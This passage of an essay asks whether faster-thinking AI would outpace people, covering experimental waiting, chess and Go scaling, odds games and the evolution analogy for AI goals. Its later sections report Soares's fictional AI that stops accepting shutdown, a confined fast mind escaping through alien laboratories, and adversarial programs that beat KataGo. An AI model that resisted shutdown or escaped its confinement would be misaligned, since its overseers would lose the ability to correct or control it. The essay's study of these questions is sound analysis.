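The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar on a small scale. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a description of one version of his model, says the model first learned from 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900, and then from more physics texts. It then practised by trial and error, with a score as feedback, on observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

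The results appear in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a *Nature* article. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, who cannot tell acceleration from gravity. The model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were connected.

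This is a poor result for the model, since the lift supplies much of the insight that made general relativity possible, but it is little evidence about larger models. Leading systems train on many trillions of tokens, and nobody can collect that much text from before 1911. *Introducing talkie* announces what its makers believe is the largest model of this kind, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text from before 1931. Even that text was contaminated with later material. According to 张, the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, and its makers found that historical sources often carry wrong dates. Experimenters therefore have to choose between weak models whose training text might not contain the answer and strong models whose training text certainly does.

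Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, expects today's large language models to fail as well. He ran no experiment, and argues from three kinds of reasoning:

- Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. It had almost nothing to work with here, because Newton's predictions were nearly perfect and left no error for a learning system to reduce.
- Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions. Zahavy thinks that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.
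- Abduction guesses an explanation for something puzzling. Einstein did this when he imagined the falling man and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of such a jump, because they have no experience of a physical world in which to imagine it.

The middle part of this argument is a large concession. Einstein and Grossmann had nearly the right equations by 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak fields. This mistake delayed them by about two years. A fast and tireless system could have found the error much sooner, without any new experiment.

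The claim about abduction is less convincing because it assumes that a model can improve only by reducing its errors in predicting data. Developers now also reward models for solving problems, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time. The 1911 test is meant to establish whether an AI that notices the conflict could also resolve it, so one cannot settle that question by definition.

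An experiment with simulated planets gives Zahavy's side some support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits but not the law of gravity. Instead, it produced a different wrong law for each system. Despite plenty of relevant data, it did not arrive at the short program that Solomonoff's procedure would have favoured.

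In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. As of July 2026, they could name AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third, which includes relativity. They think AI lacks a sense of which new ideas are worth years of effort. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues don't attribute the gap to a lack of creativity, since an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane, and Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939.

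Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws to find out whether AI or physics is the obstacle to discovering new laws. If an AI found the hidden laws but no comparable ones in our world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated, or their effects might be too expensive to measure. Faster thinking would not help much in the second case.

### Waiting for the world

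Einstein's work also shows which parts of a discovery faster thinking can shorten. He spent almost all of the eight years from his first idea to the final equations thinking and calculating, so a mind 50 times as fast might have needed about two months. It could have checked the theory against Mercury's orbit at once, because astronomers had already measured it. But they had to wait for a total solar eclipse to see starlight bend, and the one Arthur Eddington's expedition used came in May 1919.

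Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, calls the habit of ignoring such waits "thinkism". In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued against people who expected superhuman AI to bring wonders such as an end to ageing almost as soon as it arrived. He wrote that no intelligence could work out how the body functions by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because much of what it would need to know has not been published. Someone has to do experiments to find out the rest, and those can go no faster than the cells and bodies being studied.

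The cost of waiting is easy to calculate. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about a different problem, the gain from adding processors to a computer when only part of a program can run in parallel. Take a project that lasts one unit of time, with a share *w* spent waiting on the physical world and the rest spent thinking. If a machine thinks *r* times as fast, the thinking shrinks to (1 − *w*) / *r* and the waiting stays the same. The whole project then speeds up by

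1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *r*)

As *r* grows without limit, the second term disappears and the gain approaches 1 / *w*. If 10% of the project is waiting, even infinitely fast thought makes it only ten times as fast. For example, a ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. At a speed gap of 50, the thinking takes 66 days and the whole project takes a year and 66 days, compared with one year at an infinite speed gap.

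| Share spent waiting | Gain at a speed gap of 6 | At 50 | At 10,000 | With no limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 | 34 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If waiting takes up 10% of a project, using machines that think 10,000 times faster than people, instead of 50 times, increases the overall speedup by less than a fifth. Whether machines could think that fast therefore hardly matters for medicine or engineering, but it matters a good deal for work that involves almost no waiting.

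Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took an economist's approach to the same problem in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people would achieve with extra intelligence if everything else they need, such as data and laboratory time, stayed scarce. He expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Biology would speed up tenfold if about a tenth of the time it now takes were unavoidable waiting and AI cut the rest to almost nothing, but Amodei reached his figure by judgement, not from a formula.

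The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect progress to be slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from spreading it through the economy, which has usually taken decades. Where errors can kill people, an organisation has to learn what a system gets wrong by using it, and can extend that use only gradually as it learns. The developers of self-driving cars had to collect years of driving data on real roads, and a faster computer in the car would not have removed that need.

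### Fewer, better and simultaneous experiments

Amdahl's formula takes the share of waiting as fixed, but a good enough thinker could reduce it by choosing better experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 compounds, knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium, and needs a month for each test. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 43 years on average. A faster plan is to mix half of them, test the mixture, and repeat the process with whichever half contains the active compound. This takes ten tests, or ten months.

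With more thought the laboratory can finish in one month. It numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, giving each a ten-digit code, and prepares ten mixtures. A compound goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, into the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. The laboratory tests all ten mixtures at once. If it writes 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and 0 for each that doesn't, the ten results are the code of the active compound.

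Both plans use ten tests, but clever design has cut the waiting by nine tenths. Any design needs at least ten yes-or-no tests, because each yields a single bit and singling out one compound in 1,024 takes ten bits. The faster plan relies on knowing that exactly one compound works and that the others don't interfere with it. If the laboratory is wrong about either, it will have to run another round after seeing the first results.

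Leong (2026) reports in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* that AI now generates layouts for physics experiments that outperform the ones people design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that AI will also take over running experiments, using robots. Robots can save time between experiments by working through the night, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster.

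Simulation can replace some experiments. Shalyt and colleagues consider AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, the most prominent success of AI in science so far, with an accuracy beyond what decades of human effort had achieved. A researcher who once needed months in the laboratory to determine a shape can often get a good prediction in minutes. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that experimenters had already spent decades measuring.

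A simulation is also limited to the effects that its makers built in or its training data contained. Nobody could discover general relativity by studying the computer-generated apple, even for a million years. The problem is more serious for a new drug, because a trial is meant to find effects in the body that nobody knows about yet.

### Eighty-eight hours or four years

Some fields, such as mathematics, involve almost no waiting. A mathematician needs no samples or patients, and software can check many proofs within minutes or hours. In Amdahl's formula, *w* is then close to zero, so faster thinking speeds up the work almost in proportion. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős that had stood for 80 years, and OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem.

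Drug development is at the other end of the range. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes last before approval. The drug, rentosertib, is meant to treat lung scarring, and Insilico found it with the help of AI. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A machine with a speed gap of 50 would experience those years as 150 to 200 years. It could work on other drugs in that time, but it would learn the result of this trial no sooner than anyone else.

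A better drug could shorten part of the wait. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Suppose a trial needs 800 patients, clinics enrol 50 a month, and doctors follow each patient for a year. Enrolment takes 16 months and following the last patient takes 12 more, so the trial lasts 28 months. With a drug that works twice as well, the trial needs 200 patients, enrolment takes 4 months, and the trial lasts 16. Amodei made a related point in his essay, that trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly, while the Covid vaccines worked very well and were approved within a year. But the 12 months of follow-up remain in either case, and designing a drug that works twice as well takes better as well as faster thinking.

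How much physical delay protects people from a confined machine depends on what the machine is trying to do. Finding a flaw in a computer network takes very little waiting, so a faster mind gets nearly the full benefit of its speed. A plan that requires new biology or new materials has to wait for laboratory work. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, the fast-thinking humans still have to send orders to the aliens' laboratories and find an alien to mix the vials. They begin to do things "at a reasonable speed" only once their own machines are running in the aliens' world.

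## Does thinking faster amount to thinking better?

A faster mind can do what it could already do in less time, unless it has to wait for experiments. It is less clear that the extra speed lets it do anything new. Vinge made this point with a dog that thinks for a thousand years without one human insight. If the dog were shut in a yard for those years, it would find the loose board in the fence, which takes only a lot of sniffing and pawing, but it would not arrive at the idea of a prime number, because nothing that dogs do is a step towards one.

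Vinge's thought experiment about a dog's mind running at high speed is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI. A machine whose only advantage is speed may gain less than stories about nearly frozen humans suggest, because at some point extra time turns up nothing more. Those stories also leave out the more important difference if the machine has better judgement than people. Vinge calls the first case weak superhumanity and the second strong superhumanity, but these labels don't indicate how large either advantage would be.

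Vinge did not fully separate thinking faster from thinking better. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, while people can run "what-if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his account, this gain in speed comes from an ability that animals lack.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and Einstein

Writers who want to convey a gap in quality of thought usually compare humans with apes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that our fate would come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later called this the gorilla problem. Vinge had earlier objected to Good's picture of the ultraintelligent machine as a last, useful invention, because he thought such a machine would no more be our tool than we are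 the tool of chimpanzees or rabbits.

The comparison assumes that humans became dominant because each of us is cleverer than an ape, and that other minds could exceed ours by a similar step. The first assumption is only partly true. People had brains of modern size for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone planted a crop, so much of their power must come from knowledge they accumulated and passed on. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from others. Children that age are still developing, so the result doesn't show that adults and chimpanzees are equals. It does suggest that sharing knowledge helped humans overtake gorillas, and AI systems can share what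 they learn by copying it.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence long enough to include mice, chimpanzees and all possible machines. People tend to picture the two men at opposite ends. He reasoned that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated organ can work only if nearly everyone has the genes for all its main parts, and the two men therefore have brains of the same design. If he is right, a machine that has passed the chimpanzee will pass the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession, and people will experience this as a sudden jump.

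Brains of the same design can differ greatly in what they produce. Chess gives one measure of how wide the range of human ability is. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* counts about 49 years between the first complete chess program, in 1957, and the year when the highest computer rating passed the highest human one. AI crossed the range faster in mathematics. In 2021 the best language models still failed many grade-school word problems, and five years later AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős. These times depend on how hard people worked on the problem as well as on how wide the range is, but both crossings took years.

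The physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers. He argues that a person, given enough time and memory, can understand anything that any mind can, so he rejects the idea of a further step beyond human understanding. On his view, a machine could be faster than we are and remember more, but technology could give people the same speed and memory.

In a narrow sense he must be right, because a person with a pencil can carry out any program. But consider Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that Taalas built into a chip. It needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion in all. At ten seconds for each operation,

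16,000,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 5,000 years

for about three quarters of a word. The person would also understand nothing of what the sums were about, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. For any purpose with a deadline, this is no different from being unable to do it.

Better evidence for Deutsch's view is that people can learn from machines that surpass them. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, and showed example positions to four top grandmasters. All four then did better on similar positions. So part of the apparent gap in quality between human and machine chess closes once someone finds the right examples to teach from.

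### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

Testers can measure how much better a game-playing program plays when it has more time to think. They have the program play against itself, give one side twice as much time, and convert the score into rating points.

In *Doubling of time control*, a tester called fastgm repeatedly doubled the thinking time of the chess program Komodo 9.3. Going from about 10 seconds a game to 20 added 144 rating points. Every further doubling added less, and the eighth, to about 43 minutes, added 51. In total, 256 times as much thinking time added 766 points. A contributor to *Doubling of time control* fitted a curve to these results. On that curve, the next four doublings would add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points, and the total gain would never exceed about 863.

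Stronger chess programs tend to gain less from extra thinking time. In 2021 rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* tested eleven programs. Going from one second a move to two added 121 Elo points for Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700, and 38 for Stockfish 14, rated about 3700. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, puts the gain for today's best programs at almost zero.

Some of this decline comes from the scoring. Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games against the copy with twice the time, and if good play on both sides leads to a draw, even a much better move scores no extra points. Another contributor to *Doubling of time control* withdrew his general claims about gains per doubling because he had come to think that the figure depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

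Go is a cleaner test, since the usual half point in the scoring rules out draws. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found that the Go program KataGo gains about the same amount each time it doubles the number of positions it examines. It gained an estimated 834 rating points going from 1,600 positions a move to 80,000, or about 148 per doubling. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, a tester measured 168 points per doubling for another program on a phone and 147 on a faster computer, though from only 80 games each. The returns may eventually shrink, since *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a gain of 111 points for one network between 32,768 positions and 65,536.

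Wang and colleagues also estimated how well KataGo plays without search, when it makes the move its network ranks highest. That version has a rating of about 2738, the level of a weak professional. Searching 8 positions per move puts it in the world's top 500, and beyond 128 it is superhuman. At 512 it reaches about 4500, over 600 points above the best human. In Go, then, a professional's judgement with enough time produces play that no person can match. This suggests that Vinge's "weak" superhumanity, which comes from speeding up a mind, can far exceed human ability if that mind is already good.

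### A tenfold speed gain in rating points

People also play better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares strong players' performance with three minutes plus two seconds a move and with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. It estimates the difference at about 600 rating points, and gives 500 as the usual figure. Over 60 moves, the slower game allows 24 times as much time, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 110 to 130 points to a person's playing strength.

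Suppose that a chess player starts to think ten times as fast, while the clock runs as before. Ten is 2<sup>3.32</sup>, so the player gets the benefit of 3.32 doublings. At 120 points each, that is

3.32 × 120 ≈ 400 points

By the rating formula, such a lead gives an expected score of about 0.91 against an equally good player at normal speed, or about 91 points from a hundred games. The same calculation for the programs, with each one's own gain per doubling, gives very different answers:

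| Player | Gain from ten times the thinking | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, from 1,600 positions a move | 490 | 0.94 |
| Komodo 9.3, from 10 seconds a game | 420 | 0.92 |
| A person, from fast games | 400 | 0.91 |
| Fruit 2.1, from one second a move | 395 | 0.91 |
| Komodo 9.3, up to 43 minutes a game | 210 | 0.77 |
| Stockfish 14, from one second a move | 96 | 0.63 |

These figures can't safely be extended to Vinge's ratio of a million. That is about 20 doublings, which at 120 points each would gain the prisoner 2,400 points, but the curve fitted to Komodo's games levels off before 900.

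It also matters whether a program does its extra thinking in sequence or in parallel. In an older test in Stockfish's *Useful data*, one processor given eight times the normal time gained 218 points, while eight processors given the normal time gained 179. For chess, adding processors is a fairly good substitute for serial speed, though the gain is about a fifth smaller.

### How much time makes up for worse judgement

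*Useful data* also compares Stockfish 14 with Stockfish 17. In games of ten seconds a side, version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well. In games of a minute a side, it needs about 16 times as long. A speed advantage that makes up for worse judgement in a quick decision may therefore fall well short in a slow one.

Something like this probably happened between people and computers in the 1990s. Programs on home computers did best in very fast games. When each move could take days, people had the advantage, because they followed a few promising lines a long way while the programs spread their effort over many poor ones.

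More training and more thinking during play can also replace each other. In the board game Hex, players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 Hex programs with different amounts of computing power, then varied how much they thought during play. On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times the training needed about a fifteenth of the thinking to play at the same level. This stops working once a program examines only one position per move, because its thinking can't be reduced any further.

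Jones noticed that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the games, and that a much simpler contest has the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with *k* times as many draws wins with probability

*k* / (*k* + 1)

which is two thirds for *k* = 2 and 0.91 for *k* = 10, the same as for the chess player above. Jones called the match with Hex serendipity until someone finds it in other games.

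The contest still helps show what is wrong with the dog. Speed gives a player more draws, but the quality of its thinking sets the range it draws from. Suppose the human's numbers lie between 0 and 1 and the dog's between 0 and 0.9. With 50 draws, the human gets at least one number above 0.9 in 99.5% of contests, and then wins even if the dog has been drawing for a thousand years.

### Where longer thinking stops helping

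A language model thinks longer by writing more tokens before it answers. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues tested whether, on mathematics problems, it was better to let a small model think longer or to spend the same computing power on a model 14 times as large. Extra thinking worked better on problems the small model could already solve some of the time, while the larger model did better on the hardest problems. If something can check the answers, a system that finds the right one once in a hundred attempts will probably find it within a few hundred, but more attempts don't help a system that has no chance of finding it.

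Early in 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. Its score on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers. The gains had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and adding more could make the model repeat itself.

More thinking can even make answers worse. Later that year, Aryo Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but added an irrelevant probability to the question. Some Claude models got it wrong more often the longer they reasoned, because they kept trying to use the probability.

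GPT-6 Astra gains only two points on the Artificial Analysis index by writing twice as much, but this is weak evidence about open problems, where extra time may keep helping for much longer. OpenAI's agents spent about a hundred agent-years on Navier–Stokes, and presumably would not have solved it in one agent-year. The closest test of Vinge's question would be to give GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, the same hundred agent-years.

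Thinking longer doesn't reliably remove a blind spot either. Wang and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The best of them gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the whole ring. It won about 96% of its games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions a move. When KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, far more than it needs to beat any person by ordinary play, it still lost 72% of the games. Human amateurs beat these attacking programs easily. KataGo's search relies on its network to evaluate each position it reaches, so if the network evaluates rings wrongly, searching further mostly repeats the mistake.

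### A rook against a better player

Odds games measure skill against resources instead of time. The stronger side starts without some of its pieces, and the handicap at which both sides score equally shows how much material the difference in skill is worth. For decades, chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learned by playing itself, and volunteers have adapted versions of it to play with a handicap. On November 29, 2025, one of these versions played 31 slow games against players in Jerusalem, starting each game with one rook missing. The players were rated from 1900 to 2463 and were competing for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while the program played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, on a single graphics card. The program won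 18 games and lost 5.

Leela Chess Zero reports that nobody beat its program while playing at below 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Some players lost with an accuracy of 90 to 92%, because the program kept the positions so complicated that they eventually overlooked something.

Masters have fared worse in fast games. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, lost a series of blitz games 14–2 despite having an extra knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered to the first titled player to win more than they lost over 30 games against a version of Leela that gives up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players,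 succeeded, and he had a losing score on his first day.

| Program starts without | Human's time | Human players | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | All players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
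| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Titled players in Jerusalem, rated 2150 or more | 9 wins, 5 draws, 3 losses |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Mostly juniors | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Felix Xie, international master | Won 32–25 |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

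From the slow games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against it with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Extra time helps the human nearly as much as extra material. In fast games, most of the world's top 50 players would need more than an extra rook to break even.

### Why chess may mislead

These results count against the common belief that whoever starts with much more will win. The blog post *some data from leelapieceodds*, which gives results for fourteen handicaps, recommends playing the program for this reason. But chess suits a clever player unusually well. All the facts are on the board, the rules never change, and a player can test any plan exactly in their head before making a move. A human opponent can't leave the table, call for help or pause the program halfway through a game.

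The odds versions are also specialised for beating people. Lichess, which hosts them, explains that they try to exploit human play, whereas ordinary chess programs look for the best move against the strongest defence. For example, they avoid exchanging pieces even when that makes their position objectively worse. Their training used networks that imitate human players, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games. An AI that plotted against its makers would not have had a million attempts, though it might have read a great deal about people.

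The makers might not get any practice either, whereas the weaker side in chess can lose fifty times and learn from it. Xiong said he prepared by playing many one-minute games against the version without a queen, and most players of the slower queen-for-knight games had already tried the faster ones.

Some of the figures probably overstate the program's strength. *Some data from leelapieceodds* reports that its writer wins more often than the online results predict for a player of the same rating. The Jerusalem games are more reliable, since the prizes gave people a reason to try. But 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

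A novice can beat the program if its handicap is large enough. One reader of the blog post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat it when it started without its bishops and knights. He needed nine games and about 40 minutes. He attributed his win to superhuman search being much less powerful in a small space of possibilities than in a large one. Once he had exchanged most of the remaining pieces, the program had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger himself.

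## What does natural selection show about slow designers and fast minds?

Natural selection is the one real case in which a slow process produced fast, general minds that want things for themselves. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist keeps returning to human evolution because it is "our only example" of an outer process of optimisation producing a general intelligence. A chess program can win with a rook missing, but it has no aims beyond winning, so it can't show whether a superior mind would keep to its makers' purposes. Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's simulated humans have their own purposes, but both are fictional.

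The outer process is natural selection, in which genes that help their carriers leave more descendants become slightly more common each generation. In the inner process, a brain learns, plans and revises its decisions within one lifetime, sometimes within seconds. People draw two arguments from this case, one about goals and one about pace.

### Contraception and the Moon landing

Natural selection rewards only reproduction, including that of relatives who share one's genes. Our ancestors could not aim to spread their genes, because nobody knew that genes existed. Selection instead left them with desires, such as for sex and sweet food, that usually led to descendants in the environment of the time. People now understand how these desires arose, but they still use contraception. By analogy, rewarding an AI for some result need not produce an AI that wants that result, and the difference may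 not show until the AI has options it lacked in training.

Human abilities have grown much faster than natural selection changes the brain. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 15,000 generations of 20 years, and farming began only about 600 generations ago. The first powered flight and the Moon landing were 66 years apart, little more than three generations. Selection can hardly have changed the brain in that time, so nearly all the gain came from what people learned and passed on.

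Selection still acts on people, and one might expect it to correct their use of contraception eventually. A simple model shows how long this could take. Suppose a gene variant makes people want more children, and its carriers raise 10% more of them than everyone else does. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. To spread from one person in a thousand to half the population, the variant needs *n* generations, where

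1.1<sup>*n*</sup> = 999

so *n* is about 72, or roughly 1,450 years. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Since then the variant would have spread from 0.10% of people to about 0.14%.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, combined the two arguments in a prediction he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI will begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate practice in each. Similarly, humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He also expects that whatever made the AI behave well in training will fail at that point.

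He expects ability to carry over and good behaviour to break down because he thinks only ability has a single right answer. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and pebbles. The purpose it uses that thinking for is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls that purpose towards what its makers want.

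Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its researchers train an AI in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, let operators remove it from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The training goes so well that they decide the pessimists were wrong. When the AI becomes far more capable, it still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But it no longer accepts shutdown, because it can't achieve anything once it has been shut down.

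This doesn't require an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that humans surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. He also allows that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee such problems.

The weakest part of his case is that little could count against it before the turn. He expects AIs to keep improving on tests of good behaviour until then, but says this will not reassure him. He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. He admits it is inconvenient that, on his view, people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

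### Ice cream and bear fat

The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", presents the argument about goals. Soares used food to explain it to Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty things led them to eat healthily, until their descendants invented Oreos and Doritos. He said a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one after a "technological upgrade". According to AI Frontiers, the book also says that engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights produce its behaviour than biologists know about how a string of DNA does.

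In Yudkowsky's version, an alien who knows that human taste evolved to favour energy-rich food predicts that people will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they buy ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* is a report by someone who tried the bear fat and, as the title suggests, liked it. The alien had therefore predicted something that at least one person enjoys, and was wrong only about which of many rich foods would become popular. Yudkowsky would probably answer that being roughly right is not enough, because a powerful AI would produce the thing it likes best in enormous quantities. The alien would also have had trouble predicting sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

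The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book's core claim that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. His title hints at an objection. If any mind that develops in new conditions comes to want unpredictable things, the same should be true of our great-grandchildren, and few people regard them as a catastrophe. One can reply that our descendants will inherit human brains, but then the argument depends on how different an AI's mind is from ours, which the story about ice cream doesn't address.

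Barnett and colleagues complained that the book offers an extended metaphor when it needs a theory that data could refute. The most detailed attempt to replace the metaphor with a mechanism came two years before the book.

### A billion lessons, nearly all lost

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. His explanation has five steps:

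1. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, in a very large number of small adjustments.
2. The animal dies, and what it learned disappears.
3. Selection makes one small change to the genes of the species, and the next generation starts learning from scratch.
4. Humans found a way around this loss. Through culture, they pass part of what they have learned to their children.
5. Because brains learn so much faster than selection does, even a small part was enough for culture to race ahead.

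Pope assumes that a brain makes two adjustments a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. In one generation a single brain then makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

while selection makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of this learning enters the culture, culture still advances about 126,000 times as fast as the genes, which Pope rounds to 100,000. The calculation treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but nobody has measured this, so the result shows only that the ratio could be enormous.

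AI developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. To help plan GPT-4, OpenAI did test runs that each used between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the final run's computing power. It would have taken a thousand of the largest test runs to use as much computing power as the final run.

Pope concedes that developers usually train a new model from scratch, and so throw away what the old one learned. But the new run is so much larger that the loss hardly matters. If each model uses *g* times the computing power of the last, then all earlier models together used

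1/*g* + 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> + 1/*g*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (*g* − 1)

of what the newest one uses. Pope doesn't put a number on *g*. If it is 5, the total is a quarter, so a perfect way of saving all earlier training would add only 25%. Early humans had far more to gain. If 15,000 generations of equal size had each learned from scratch, saving everything would have given the last one 15,000 times what it learned for itself. Both figures are upper limits, since people and models learn many of the same things again each time.

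Pope concluded that developers could repeat what happened to humans only by doing something very strange. They would have to build an inner learner whose own training took no account of human values, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compared evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but the only lesson for other car makers is not to use landmines.

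Pope separately answers the argument about contraception by pointing out that each person's brain starts learning at birth, in the surroundings of its own time. The argument treats the human mind as one system that was trained on the savannah and then used in the modern world. Pope instead compares ancient and modern people to two copies of a system that developers trained on different data, and nobody would be surprised if those copies behaved differently.

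This works well for habits and tastes that people acquire, but less well for inborn drives. Babies like sugar without being taught to, and natural selection set that preference long before sweet shops existed. The drive stayed the same while the surroundings changed, which is the mismatch Soares had in mind.

Pope still thought AI progress could speed up suddenly, because AI systems might do AI research or collect their own training data. He didn't expect this to undo alignment. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the 88 method-advance pairs to clash badly. An engineer might have to adjust a method after changing a model's design, but would not have to start again.

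### Is one case evidence?

Pope's essay won first prize in Open Philanthropy's Worldviews Contest, which prompted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) to reply in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought Pope's three conditions were much stricter than necessary, because an inner learner only has to be better at what matters, not billions of times stronger, to escape the outer process's control. For example, reproduction still limits culture, since a religious community made up entirely of monks can't grow by having children, but this limit has not kept culture in line with reproduction.

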